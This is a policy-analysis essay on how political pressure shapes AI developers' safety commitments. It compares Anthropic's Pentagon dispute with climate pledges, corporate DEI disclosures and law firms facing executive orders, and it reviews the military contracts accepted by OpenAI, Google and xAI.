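Developers can reasonably reply that some promises are vague because nobody knows exactly which test score shows that a model would help someone build a weapon. A company that commits to a threshold of 60 percent may later learn that a model scoring 40 percent was already dangerous, or that the test measured the wrong thing. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be practical when the science is unsettled, and that a company may revise a commitment because it has learned something.

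Their scores partly support this defense. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 75 percent on governance but only 39 percent on analyzing and evaluating risk, where the methods are less mature. However, the typical company scored only 20 percent on governance, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Scientific uncertainty can't explain that omission, because a developer doesn't need better science to appoint a risk officer or say who approves a release.

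An honest developer can also be precise about what it does not know. It could write, "We do not yet know the right threshold. We will publish one by June 30 or explain why we cannot." Outsiders could check that promise on July 1. When a developer changes a clause, it can publish the old text and its reasons, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its framework in February. The reasons may be bad, but readers can argue with them. Stelling and colleagues point out that without such a record, outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has learned something or lowered its standards.

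### What a private promise can do

A developer that dislikes both options can write a clear promise and keep it private. A contract clause that forbids a customer from using a model for domestic surveillance binds the customer even if no one else has read it. If the developer discovers a breach, it can object, and perhaps sue or stop supplying the model.

A private promise can also reassure staff. An engineer who is thinking of resigning over military work may stay after reading the clause in the contract. If managers only describe the clause, the engineer has less reason to believe them. In the two-audience model, a developer that speaks to staff and officials separately can tell each group what it wants to hear. Showing staff the text that the customer signed largely solves this problem, but it makes a leak more likely.

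Farrell and Gibbons left open what a listener should conclude when someone says privately what they could have said in public. An employee who receives a private promise could explain it in at least two ways. The company may fear punishment, or it may have made a conflicting promise to someone else.

The public gets much less from a private promise. People may benefit from the restriction, for example when a contract prevents surveillance of them, but they can't credit the developer for a clause they have never seen. If the developer announces that its contract has "strong protections" but withholds the text, outsiders again have only a vague public promise.

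### Choosing among four options

A simple calculation shows how these choices depend on the size of the threat. Suppose a clear public promise is worth 5 to a developer, a vague one 3, a private one 2 and silence 0. The chance that officials will punish the developer is 40 percent for the clear promise, 10 percent for the vague one, and 5 percent for the private one, which might leak. Silence is safe. If punishment would cost the developer L, the expected values are:

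Clear: 5 − 0.4L

Vague: 3 − 0.1L

Private: 2 − 0.05L

Silence: 0

The clear promise is best until L reaches about 6.7. A vague promise is best from there to 20, and a private promise is best from 20 to 40. Above 40, the developer promises nothing.

These chances assume that officials mostly punish what a developer says in public. The district court and the appeals court disagreed about whether officials did this. If officials instead punish a clear restriction wherever it appears, including in a contract, a private promise also carries a 40 percent chance of punishment and is worth 2 − 0.4L. That is always 3 less than the clear public promise, so the developer never promises privately. The vague promise still carries a 10 percent risk because it doesn't clearly forbid anything.

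| Loss if punished (L) | Clear | Vague | Private, if officials punish publicity | Private, if officials punish the term | Best choice if officials punish publicity | Best choice if officials punish the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 0 | Clear | Clear |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −2 | Vague | Vague |
| 25 | −5.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −8 | Private | Vague |
| 35 | −9.0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −12 | Private | Silence |
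| 50 | −15.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −18 | Silence | Silence |

In the second case, the developer stays vague until L reaches 30, then goes silent. For losses between 20 and 30, it replaces a private restriction with a vague public statement, which gives the public more to read while leaving the customer with fewer limits. For losses between 30 and 40, it drops the restriction without replacing it.

The results also depend on how much a vague promise is worth. If engineers and customers recognized the vagueness and valued the promise at only 1, a private promise would be both more valuable and safer than a vague one in the first case. The developer would never choose a vague promise, and would switch from a clear promise to a private one when the threatened loss reached about 8.6. Experts who expose vague wording could therefore push some developers into secrecy, while encouraging others that face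 smaller threats to stick with clear promises.

Anthropic's behavior does not fit this example. It kept its red lines in February, when punishment was close to certain rather than 40 percent likely as in the example. If punishment were certain, the developer in the example would abandon its clear promise once the loss exceeded about 2.2, less than half of what the promise was worth to it. Either Anthropic valued its red lines far more than this developer would, or it expected the courts and its supporters to limit the damage.

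A developer that has already published a clear promise also faces embarrassment if it withdraws it. If that embarrassment counts as a loss of 1, the developer will keep its promise until L reaches 10, while a developer writing its first policy will choose vague wording once L reaches 6.7. A threat between those two levels would therefore affect only new promises.

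## What political punishment did to companies in other industries

American officials were punishing companies for their public positions before the dispute with Anthropic. They targeted banks and fund managers over climate pledges, large employers over diversity programs, and law firms over the clients they had represented. Hundreds of companies had to decide how to respond, so researchers could count their choices, which is difficult with only a dozen AI developers.

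Accounting scholars had a theory of this behavior by 1978, when Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman argued that high profits attract taxes, regulation and antitrust suits, which they called political costs. Companies that fear these costs have a reason to look less profitable than they are, and the largest have the most reason because politicians notice them first. They found support for this theory in companies' letters about a proposed rule on accounting for inflation. Larger companies were more likely to favor the rule if it would lower their reported earnings.

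A company that goes quiet about a promise may be worried about investors rather than the government. In a 2015 paper on American electric utilities, Eun-Hee Kim and Thomas Lyon compared the cuts in greenhouse gases that utilities reported to the government with the actual changes in their emissions. Some utilities exaggerated their cuts, but others reported less than they had achieved, which Kim and Lyon called brownwashing. They attributed it mainly to concern that investors might see environmental spending as a waste of money.

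A company under pressure can describe the same program in other terms, continue it without telling anyone, or end it. Fear of punishment is one possible reason for any of these changes, but companies also respond to new laws and stricter enforcement, and they drop pledges that are no longer profitable.

### Climate alliances

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance was a UN-backed group whose members promised to cut the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050. It began in 2021 and had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Banks started to leave in late 2024, after Trump won the presidential election. Sustainable Investor reported that the alliance tried to keep the others by loosening its rules on alignment with the Paris climate agreement. The remaining members still voted to close it in October 2025.

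A sister group for asset managers suspended its activities in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left (ESG Dive, 2025). In October it stopped asking members to commit to net zero by 2050, citing "jurisdictional realities" (Bloomberg Law, *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals*, 2025).

Much of the pressure came from the states. A 2021 Texas law bars state pension funds from investing in financial companies that "boycott" energy companies, and bars public bodies from signing most contracts with those financial companies. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued three large fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had conspired to reduce coal production. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in August 2025. Some members of Congress also alleged that belonging to the banking alliance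 broke antitrust law (Insurance Journal, *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members*, 2025).

Texas's threat also cost its own local governments money. The economists Daniel Garrett and Ivan Ivanov studied the boycott law together with a similar law protecting gun companies. After the laws took effect, five of the largest underwriters, the banks that sell bonds to investors, left the state's municipal bond market. Garrett and Ivanov compared Texas borrowers that had relied on those banks with borrowers that had not, and estimated that local governments would pay $303 million to $532 million in extra interest on what they borrowed in the first eight months. Texas kept the laws anyway, much as a chain store may accept a costly price war to deter later rivals.

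Banks' responses to the antitrust claims can help show whether they were reacting to legal risk or to a more general fear of looking hostile to oil companies. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors and applies much less to a target that one bank sets for itself. A bank worried about antitrust would therefore leave the alliance and keep its own target, while a bank afraid of looking hostile would have reason to give up both.

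Most of the big American banks left the alliance but kept their own climate targets. Wells Fargo abandoned its 2050 goal and its interim targets for 2030, but the other five major US banks still had theirs in March 2025, according to the Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. Singapore's three largest banks also kept their net-zero plans after the alliance closed, although they face less American political pressure. Singapore Law Watch (2025) attributed the first departures to concern about antitrust lawsuits. There is therefore good evidence that legal risk led banks to leave, at least for the early months. But the antitrust allegations came from politicians, and a bank's lawyers could fear the political consequences of a case even if they expected to win it.

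Some companies had gone quiet about their climate goals before Trump's second administration. In 2022, South Pole, a climate consultancy, surveyed about 1,200 companies with net-zero goals and found that roughly a quarter of those with science-based targets were keeping the targets but did not plan to publicize them. Fear of that administration cannot explain their silence, and a company could have been worried about activists accusing it of exaggeration. The survey also had no comparison group.

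*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) tested whether banks' net-zero pledges had changed anything. It used European credit registers, which record banks' loans to companies, to compare banks that had made pledges with banks that had not. The banks with pledges did not cut lending to the polluting sectors they had promised to decarbonize or lend more to renewable energy projects. Their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets or reduce their verified emissions. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even moderate effects.

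An earlier version of the paper, which covered 19 European countries, found that the largest banks and those already most exposed to polluting industries were the most likely to sign. Sastry and colleagues describe these as the banks that would have had to change the most to keep the promise. Such a bank could sign when climate pledges were popular and leave when they became a liability, without changing its lending at either point.

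If the American banks were similar to the European ones, political pressure ended a public promise but changed lending very little, because the pledges had barely affected it. The American banks may not have been similar, however. The lending data are European and predate the departures, which American banks led. Many of the targets also had deadlines in 2030 or later, so the pledges might have started to affect lending if they had survived.

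### Diversity statements in annual reports

Researchers have far better data on diversity programs. On January 21, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14173, which encouraged companies to end diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs and told federal agencies to combat illegal ones. Public companies must file an annual report, Form 10-K, with the securities regulator, so anyone can compare one year's report with the next.

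Two articles in a series from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance tracked these reports across the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The 2025 figures below come from *Evolving DEI Disclosure Practices in SEC Filings* (2025), and the 2024 and 2026 figures come from *Evolving Legal and Regulatory Dynamics for DEI Challenges* (2026).

| Share of S&P 500 companies whose annual report had | 2024 | 2025 | Early 2026 |
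|---|---|---|---|
| Any diversity-related disclosure | 97% | 78% | 55% |
| The term "DEI" or similar | 90% | 34% | 8% |

In 2025 the share of companies using the term "DEI" fell by 56 percentage points, while the share disclosing anything about diversity fell by only 19. At least 44 percent of companies were still writing about diversity that year without calling it DEI. The next year, use of the term fell by another 26 points, and the share disclosing anything fell by 23, more than in 2025. Companies retreated from clear language to vaguer language and then to silence, as the calculation in the previous section predicts when a threat grows.

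The speed of the first change also suggests that it was mostly wording. Many large companies file their annual report in February, so in 2025 their lawyers had only weeks to respond to the order. Deleting an acronym from a report takes less time than dismantling a recruitment program.

The Conference Board's *DEI in Transition* (2025) looked more closely at 81 of the largest 100 companies, all of which had filed in both years. Half had materially changed how they described diversity. Eleven percent had removed the acronym altogether, 16 percent had dropped a separate diversity section, and 10 percent no longer mentioned a diversity council or task force. A company that stops mentioning its council may have kept it, so these counts don't measure how many programs ended.

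Companies also stopped publishing facts that outsiders could check. The share of S&P 500 companies disclosing data on women in management fell from 71.2 percent in 2024 to 55.1 percent in 2025, according to Conference Board figures in HR Dive (2025). The share disclosing how many women sat on the board fell from 90.5 to 60.4 percent. These omissions hide more than replacing "DEI" with "inclusion" does, because without the number of women managers it is much harder for anyone to see whether a company is hiring fewer of them.

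Some of this fall in disclosure followed a change in law. The share of S&P 500 companies that did not disclose the racial diversity of their board rose from 2.5 to 33.9 percent in one year. In December 2024, a federal appeals court had struck down a Nasdaq rule that required listed companies to publish board diversity data, so Nasdaq companies may have stopped because they no longer had to publish it, not because they feared retaliation. The rule did not cover companies listed only on the New York Stock Exchange or data on women in management, so the ruling explains only part of the fall.

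Enforcement changed too. Executive Order 14173 requires federal contractors to certify that they run no illegal diversity programs. A false certification can expose them to liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses, and the Justice Department set up a unit to bring such cases (Blank Rome, *Living With The EO 14173 Certification Requirement For Federal Contractors*). A company's published diversity target could then become evidence against it, so its general counsel could advise deleting the target even if the company expected no political hostility.

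Legal risk is hard to separate from political punishment here, because the government changed enforcement much more than the law. Trump signed another order on contractors in March 2026. Lawyers at the employment firm Littler concluded that it prohibits only unequal treatment by race or ethnicity, which was already unlawful, and does not seem to change what contractors may legally do. But it requires them to renounce certain diversity activities in their contracts and to open their records. The government expects to collect data from more than 6,000 contractors a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Agencies Launch Contractor Inquiries to Enforce Anti-DEI Order* (2026). In October a federal judge in Maryland refused to block the order, finding that its critics had not shown that it likely violated free speech, as Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule* reported.

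In *Sentiment and Sustainability*, Artiga Gonzalez and Calluzzo (2025) measured how American companies wrote about diversity and the environment in the same filings. Language about diversity declined while language about the environment held steady, even though the Trump administration disliked both. The difference suggests that companies cut back on subjects to which the government had attached certifications, investigations and damages, rather than on everything Trump opposed. Environmental language may also have held steady because investors rely more on environmental information, which securities law may require a company to disclose if it affects the business.

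If fear of the government was driving companies, federal contractors should have changed the most. *Corporate Diversity Goals Vanish in Wake of Trump EO*, a Bloomberg Law analysis from March 2025, named contractors as the companies that complied at once. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that works mainly for the government, changed its practices within weeks, disbanding its diversity organization and abandoning its diversity goals, according to Washington Technology's *DEI programs vanish across the GovCon landscape* (2025).

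Nobody appears to have published a comparison of federal contractors with similar companies that have no federal contracts, which would settle the matter. The 1792 Exchange, a conservative group that campaigns against corporate activism, reviewed the 100 largest contractors, which together hold more than $424 billion in federal awards. The group wrote in The Washington Times (2026) that many had scaled back their diversity programs but that the changes were "more limited than they appear". The review had no comparison group, and the 1792 Exchange has an interest in finding hidden diversity programs because it campaigns against them. Trade journalists without that motive also reported that some companies had changed their language but not their policies, which HR Brew calls "diversity hushing".

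Some companies cut the diversity work itself. The retreat eliminated thousands of diversity jobs, according to data that the analytics firm Revelio Labs prepared for a news story described by the Online News Association. The data don't show whether companies cut the jobs out of fear or to save money on programs their executives had never valued.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, compared S&P 500 companies that kept their diversity commitments after the order with those that rolled them back. The companies that kept them did no worse in share price or revenue, according to HRD's *Turns out, keeping DEI didn't cost companies a thing*. This weakens profit as an explanation for the rollbacks, because if abandoning the commitments had been good business, the companies that did so should have performed better. The finding does not prove that fear of punishment was unfounded,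 because companies with the most to lose from the government may have retreated first, and those that kept their commitments may have been safe anyway.

Activists were already boycotting and suing companies over diversity programs before Trump returned to office. Yet 97 percent of S&P 500 companies still disclosed something about diversity in their 2024 annual reports. The earlier pressure had barely affected these reports, and the collapse began in the first filing season after the order.

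### Law firms

In March and April 2025, Trump signed executive orders against five large law firms: Perkins Coie, Paul Weiss, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. The firms had represented his opponents, employed lawyers who had investigated him, or taken up causes he disliked. The orders restricted their lawyers' access to federal buildings and officials and suspended security clearances. They also required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms (Washington Examiner, *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*). As with Anthropic, the greatest danger came through other companies that needed the government's goodwill.

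Paul Weiss settled within days. Its chairman told colleagues that resisting could have driven away enough clients to destroy the firm, according to Reuters (2025). Eight more firms made deals before any order named them. Together the nine pledged $940 million in free legal services, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Drops Court Fight Against Law Firms Targeted in Orders*. Four of them pledged $125 million each and agreed to stop using the DEI label, and the federal employment commission dropped its investigations into their diversity practices.

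The law firms' deals were vague pledges to work on subjects such as "fairness" in the justice system, support for veterans and antisemitism. Reuters could not identify any specific request from the administration. According to *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (Masnick, 2026), it was still unclear by July 2026 how much of this work the firms had done, and the agreements had started a new quarrel with Trump. The vague wording let the firms settle quickly, but it also left them exposed if an official had a different idea of what they had promised.

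The other four firms named in the orders sued and won. The retaliation was easier to prove than in Anthropic's case because the orders stated their reasons. The judge who ruled for Jenner & Block wrote that the order against the firm "makes no bones about why it chose its target" (text published by FindLaw). In the last ruling, in June 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that every court to consider one of the orders had permanently blocked it in full (*Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President*, 2025).

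On March 2, 2026, Justice Department lawyers told the D.C. Circuit that they would drop the government's appeals, then changed their minds, and the court let the appeals continue. Three judges heard the case on May 14. One of them, Neomi Rao, later joined the ruling against Anthropic. Bloomberg Law predicted a decision within weeks in *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*, but the court does not appear to have issued one by early December.

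Reuters searched federal court records to see whether large law firms had stopped challenging the government, identifying their lawyers by the email addresses on each docket. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Is Standing Down* (2025) summarized a separate Washington Post count of lawsuits over executive orders.

| Measure | Trump's first term | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| 50 largest firms' share of suits under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for challenging federal agencies (Reuters) | Almost 9% of 3,400 | About 3% of 865, by July 2025 |
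| 100 largest firms' share of immigration suits (Reuters) | About 2.5% | 0.6% in 2025 |
| Large firms' share of suits over executive orders, January to mid-September (Post) | Roughly 75% | 15% |

These shares make the retreat look larger than it was, because far more suits were being filed. Nine percent of 3,400 is about 300 suits over four years, or 38 every six months. Three percent of 865 is 26 suits in roughly six months. The largest firms' share fell by two-thirds, but the number of suits they filed fell by only about a third. beSpacific's *Nation's biggest law firms back off from challenging Trump policies* reports that the Post counted nearly 400 suits in the second-term period, and 15 percent of those is about 60. Large firms filed fewer than before only if the first-term period had more than 80 suits in total.

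Large firms could have taken more cases, though, and nonprofits were asking them to. Reuters contacted more than 70 advocacy groups, and at least a dozen of the 33 that answered said law firms had already backed away from helping them. Groups with a complaint may have been more likely to reply. A partner at one large firm told ProPublica that firms across the profession were turning down cases they would have competed for during Trump's first term.

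Smaller firms and public interest groups filled much of the gap. Karp (2026), in *Nonprofits, Not BigLaw, Lead Legal Challenges To Trump*, reviewed more than 400 suits from the first year of Trump's second term and found that public interest groups were handling most of them. Small firms have fewer corporate clients that depend on the government, so fear of punishment could explain the pattern. But a civil rights firm with about 20 lawyers does different work from a corporate firm with thousands, and might have taken these cases anyway.

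Law firms that the orders never named also pulled back. Reuters found that 20 of the 100 highest-earning firms had sued the first Trump administration but had not yet filed a similar case against the second. Only nine firms had made deals with the administration, so at least 11 of the 20 had held back without promising anything. Goodwin Procter took part in 15 such suits during the first term, including five in its opening months, but none in 2025. Some of these firms had faced government pressure, since the employment commission demanded hiring data from 20 large firms in March 2025.

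Court victories did not lead the firms to return to these cases that year. The last of the four rulings came in June 2025, but the Post's count ran to mid-September and Karp's review covered a full year. A ruling protects only the firm that sued, so another firm deciding whether to take an immigration case still had to expect months of litigation and nervous clients if the president targeted it next.

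Some law firms that appear from court dockets to have stopped opposing the administration were still helping in secret. The director of free legal work at one leading firm told Reuters that it would no longer put its name on filings against the administration but would still help confidentially with research and briefs. At least three firms agreed to help a Washington advocacy group only if it never disclosed their work without written consent. The group's director had reviewed at least 1,000 such agreements over 15 years and had never seen that condition. Because dockets don't show anonymous help, counts based on them overstate how much the firms' practice changed. Paul Weiss said its pro bono hours had risen but would not say whether any went to cases against the government.

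Forty-six of the 50 highest-earning firms also removed or altered references to diversity on their websites, and 17 rewrote descriptions of their pro bono work to leave out contentious areas such as immigration. The employment commission's investigations may explain the diversity edits better than the orders do. No comparable legal change explains the immigration edits or the refusal to take immigration cases, because representing an immigrant against the government was as lawful in 2025 as in 2017.

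One managing partner defended a deal by telling colleagues, "Without our clients, there is no Firm." The firm was protecting its income, which was in danger because the president might punish its clients. This is the clearest example in the three industries of fear changing what companies did, as well as what they said.

### How close these cases are to AI

The treatment of the law firms is the closest match for the dispute over usage restrictions. In both cases officials singled out particular companies, threatened their other customers, and wanted the conduct itself to stop. A developer that drops a restriction on surveillance acts similarly to a law firm that refuses immigration cases, regardless of what either says publicly.

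The timing of the law firms' decisions to fight or settle may also be a guide. Four of the five firms named in an order went to court, while eight others settled before they were named in one. A company that has already been punished has suffered much of the damage and can ask a judge to strike down the punishment, while a company that is only threatened can still avoid the damage by making a deal. After February 27, Anthropic had already been punished, and its rivals were only threatened. But a threat does not always produce a deal. When Kirkland & Ellis, the country's largest law firm, invited other firms under investigation to negotiate together, several declined.

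AI developers may have stronger reasons than law firms to refuse, because their best staff are scarcer. Seven partners left Willkie Farr & Gallagher over its settlement and joined Cooley, which had represented one of the firms that fought. Nearly a dozen left Paul Weiss over its settlement to join a new firm. The prospect of such losses did not stop nine firms from settling, even though partners who leave can take their clients with them. An AI researcher who leaves takes knowledge but not the computing supply, and a developer may judge that it can replace a few dozen employees more easily than a chip supplier.

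The diversity figures are more relevant to frontier safety frameworks. In both cases a company describes its own conduct in a public document that it can edit quickly, and outsiders can see the text much more easily than the program it describes. But the government investigated diversity programs and demanded that contractors renounce them. It has made no such demand about safety testing, and California now fines developers for violating their own frameworks. A lawyer who advised deleting a diversity target in 2025 would have to weigh the legal risk of keeping a testing commitment against the legal risk of deleting it.

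The March 2026 diversity order requires contractors to accept a contract clause, just as the Pentagon requires AI suppliers to accept "all lawful uses". A company can satisfy either clause on paper and change little in practice. But a contractor can hide a diversity program from its customer more easily than an AI supplier can hide usage restrictions, because the Pentagon would soon notice if a model kept refusing its requests.

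Climate pledges are a poorer match for AI safety commitments because AI developers publish their frameworks separately, which gives antitrust lawyers less to object to than an alliance of nearly 150 banks did. A joint promise by several developers to pause their work would be more exposed to antitrust objections. The study of European lending raises a harder problem for measuring deterrence in AI, because a researcher would first have to show that a safety promise had changed how a developer tested or released its models. If it had not, we could learn something about the politics of making promises from its disappearance, but very little about safety.

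A similar retreat by AI developers would also be harder to detect. A nonprofit that a law firm turns away can tell a reporter, but when a developer decides not to run a safety test, nobody outside the company is waiting for it.

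## How other developers answered the Pentagon's demand

Three of Anthropic's rivals had almost the same Pentagon contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. By February 2026 ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available on the military's unclassified systems, but only Claude was on the classified ones.

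The "all lawful uses" term hardly mattered for unclassified work. One person in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* said staff there would mostly be making PowerPoint slides a little faster. But developers had to accept the term if they wanted to sell for use on classified networks, which carry sensitive intelligence work, weapons development and battlefield operations. xAI, OpenAI and Google all accepted it within nine weeks.

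### Promises they had already dropped

OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until the company deleted the ban in 2024, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Google had a narrower pledge. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles promising not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google removed this pledge from its website in February 2025.

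Both changes came before the government punished Anthropic, so the punishment can't explain them. OpenAI deleted its ban under the previous administration. Google acted within weeks of Trump's return to office and may have wanted to please him, but this was a year before Hegseth's ultimatum, and officials were not yet threatening AI developers over such pledges. Google received its Pentagon award five months after its change. The simplest explanation is that both companies had come to see the military as a customer.

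xAI seems to have had no such promise to drop. Just Security's *Big Tech’s Moment of Truth on AI Safety* credited all four developers with red lines on some high-risk uses, but gave no example of a military restriction at xAI. Musk had mocked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" for their approach to safety.

By 2026, none of the three had a general ban on military work, but OpenAI and Google still said they opposed mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons without human control. The Pentagon's demand tested whether they would insist on those limits in a contract.

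### Three agreements in nine weeks

xAI gave in first, if it ever resisted. Before any punishment, a senior official told Axios that one of the three companies was "ok with 'all lawful use' at any classification level", and another source identified it as xAI. The company had signed by February 23, the day before Hegseth's ultimatum, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

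OpenAI was more reluctant. On February 23, a source told Axios that it was still "not close to getting a deal", although the Pentagon had revived the talks with new urgency because it might soon lose access to Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that four days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly backed Anthropic for standing firm, then within hours announced OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon. He later called the deal "definitely rushed".

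Google took two months longer, amending its existing contract on April 27 to allow Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reported that more than 560 employees had published a letter that day urging the company to refuse.

| Company | Earlier restriction on military use | Accepted the term | What the public can read of the classified agreement |
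|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | None known | By February 23 | No contract text |
| OpenAI | General ban, deleted in 2024 | February 27 | Selected clauses and a redacted amendment |
| Google | No weapons or abusive surveillance, removed in February 2025 | April 27 | Phrases quoted in the press |

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with eight companies. Besides these three (xAI now belongs to Musk's SpaceX), they were Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Reflection and Oracle, which the Pentagon added a few hours later (Breaking Defense, 2026). Meta was not on the list. In a July letter to Hegseth, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had disclosed nothing about the contracts' terms except that they allowed "lawful operational use". She asked for the full text, including changes either side had proposed during negotiations.

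### What OpenAI's contract forbids

OpenAI has published more of its contract than any other company that accepted the term. It published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) on February 28 and added two clauses on March 2 after heavy criticism.

| Subject | What OpenAI published | Does it go beyond existing law and policy? |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes" | No. Anthropic refused this term |
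| Autonomous weapons | The system will not independently direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No, unless the contract preserves today's policy |
| Weapons testing | Verification and testing under a 2023 Pentagon directive | No, with the same exception |
| High-stakes decisions | The system will not take decisions that already require human approval | No |
| Private information | The Pentagon will obey the Fourth Amendment and surveillance statutes, with no "unconstrained monitoring" | No |
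| Policing | No domestic law enforcement except where the law permits it | No |
| Domestic surveillance (added March 2) | No intentional surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" | Possibly |
| Purchased data (added March 2) | No deliberate tracking of Americans, including with data bought from companies | Yes |
| Intelligence agencies (announced March 2) | The Pentagon "affirmed" that agencies such as the NSA will not use the service | Unclear, since OpenAI did not publish a clause |

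OpenAI accepted much weaker limits on weapons than Anthropic had insisted on. Anthropic wanted to bar the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, even where the law allowed it. OpenAI's clause applies only where another rule already requires human control, and Warren pointed out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The main rule is a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

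OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so its limits would still apply if the Pentagon loosened its directive. If so, the clause would add protection when the Pentagon changed its policy. But the published wording only partly supports this reading. The sentence about testing gives the directive's date, January 25, 2023, while the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. The rest of the contract may settle the point, but OpenAI has not released it.

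OpenAI did better on surveillance, though only after amending its contract. The February text protected "private information" but, as Axios explained, would have left location records, browsing histories and financial data from brokers available. Legal experts told Nolan that current law lets the government buy Americans' data from commercial brokers and have AI combine it, which amounts in practice to mass surveillance. Amodei had also worried that AI makes possible surveillance that the law does not forbid. The amendment explicitly covers purchased data, a restriction that existing law does not impose and that comes fairly close to one of Anthropic's red lines.

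Critics think the qualifying words in OpenAI's contract undo its limits on surveillance. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), a former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI called "intentional" a "get out of jail free card". Intelligence agencies often collect Americans' data while targeting foreigners, and they regard this "incidental" collection as lawful. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would consider it "surveillance" for an AI model to compile files on citizens from existing databases. Carson and The Intercept both have an interest here, since Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds and The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright. Still, the contract language that OpenAI published does not define "surveillance", "tracking" or "monitoring".

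The assurance about the NSA is also narrower than it sounds, because it did not rule out work close to the agency. Poulson found that OpenAI had a $3.5 million contract with U.S. Cyber Command when it gave the assurance. The contract did not break OpenAI's word, since Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency. But Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, used to run both organizations at once.

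The Pentagon may have given OpenAI something it had denied Anthropic. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new wording proved the fight "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", and blamed Anthropic's "personal vendettas". If the restriction actually limits the Pentagon, this supports Judge Lin's view that officials objected more to Anthropic's public conduct than to its terms. If the qualifying words keep it from doing so, OpenAI accepted what Anthropic had refused, as the appeals court's account would suggest. Warren asked Hegseth whether other companies had received offers that Anthropic had not.

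### Technical safeguards in place of contract terms

OpenAI's main argument is that it can enforce its red lines itself, without relying on the clauses. For this reason, it says, its agreement has "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". The model runs only in the cloud, and OpenAI keeps control of its "safety stack", the protective software around the model, including classifiers that detect forbidden requests. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the military, and the company can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it.

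This argument has some merit. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its usage policy with the Pentagon, so a working filter might well stop more misuse than a stricter clause. A filter can also block a request without anyone first deciding whether it is legal.

Cloud hosting works less well as a safeguard for weapons, because a model in a data center can still choose targets. OpenAI says autonomous weapons would need a model running on "edge" devices, meaning computers in the field such as those aboard a drone, and its contract does not allow this. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March that U.S. Central Command had used Claude in its bombing of Iran for purposes including "target identification", according to The Intercept. Cloud hosting did not prevent that use, and a human decision to fire separates it from autonomous warfare.

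It is also unclear how much control OpenAI has. CNBC reported that Altman told staff Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract. In September, The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers through a freedom of information lawsuit, including OpenAI's amendment of February 27. The government completely blacked out the amendment's section headed "System Oversight". The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but this means little because the government had not yet handed over their agreements for classified work.

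*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version of the contract in which the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates", and a separate paper, signed by both sides on February 6, that appeared to accept that version. OpenAI said it had rejected the wording and that the final contract left it out. A government lawyer first confirmed that this version was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. If OpenAI's account is right, the company privately refused a Pentagon request and suffered no known penalty. Otherwise, it had agreed to weaken the safeguard it later presented as its best protection.

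An effective filter could still cause the dispute OpenAI was trying to avoid. The appeals court counted the restrictions that Anthropic trained into Claude against the company. OpenAI would face a similar complaint if its software blocked something the Pentagon considered lawful and important.

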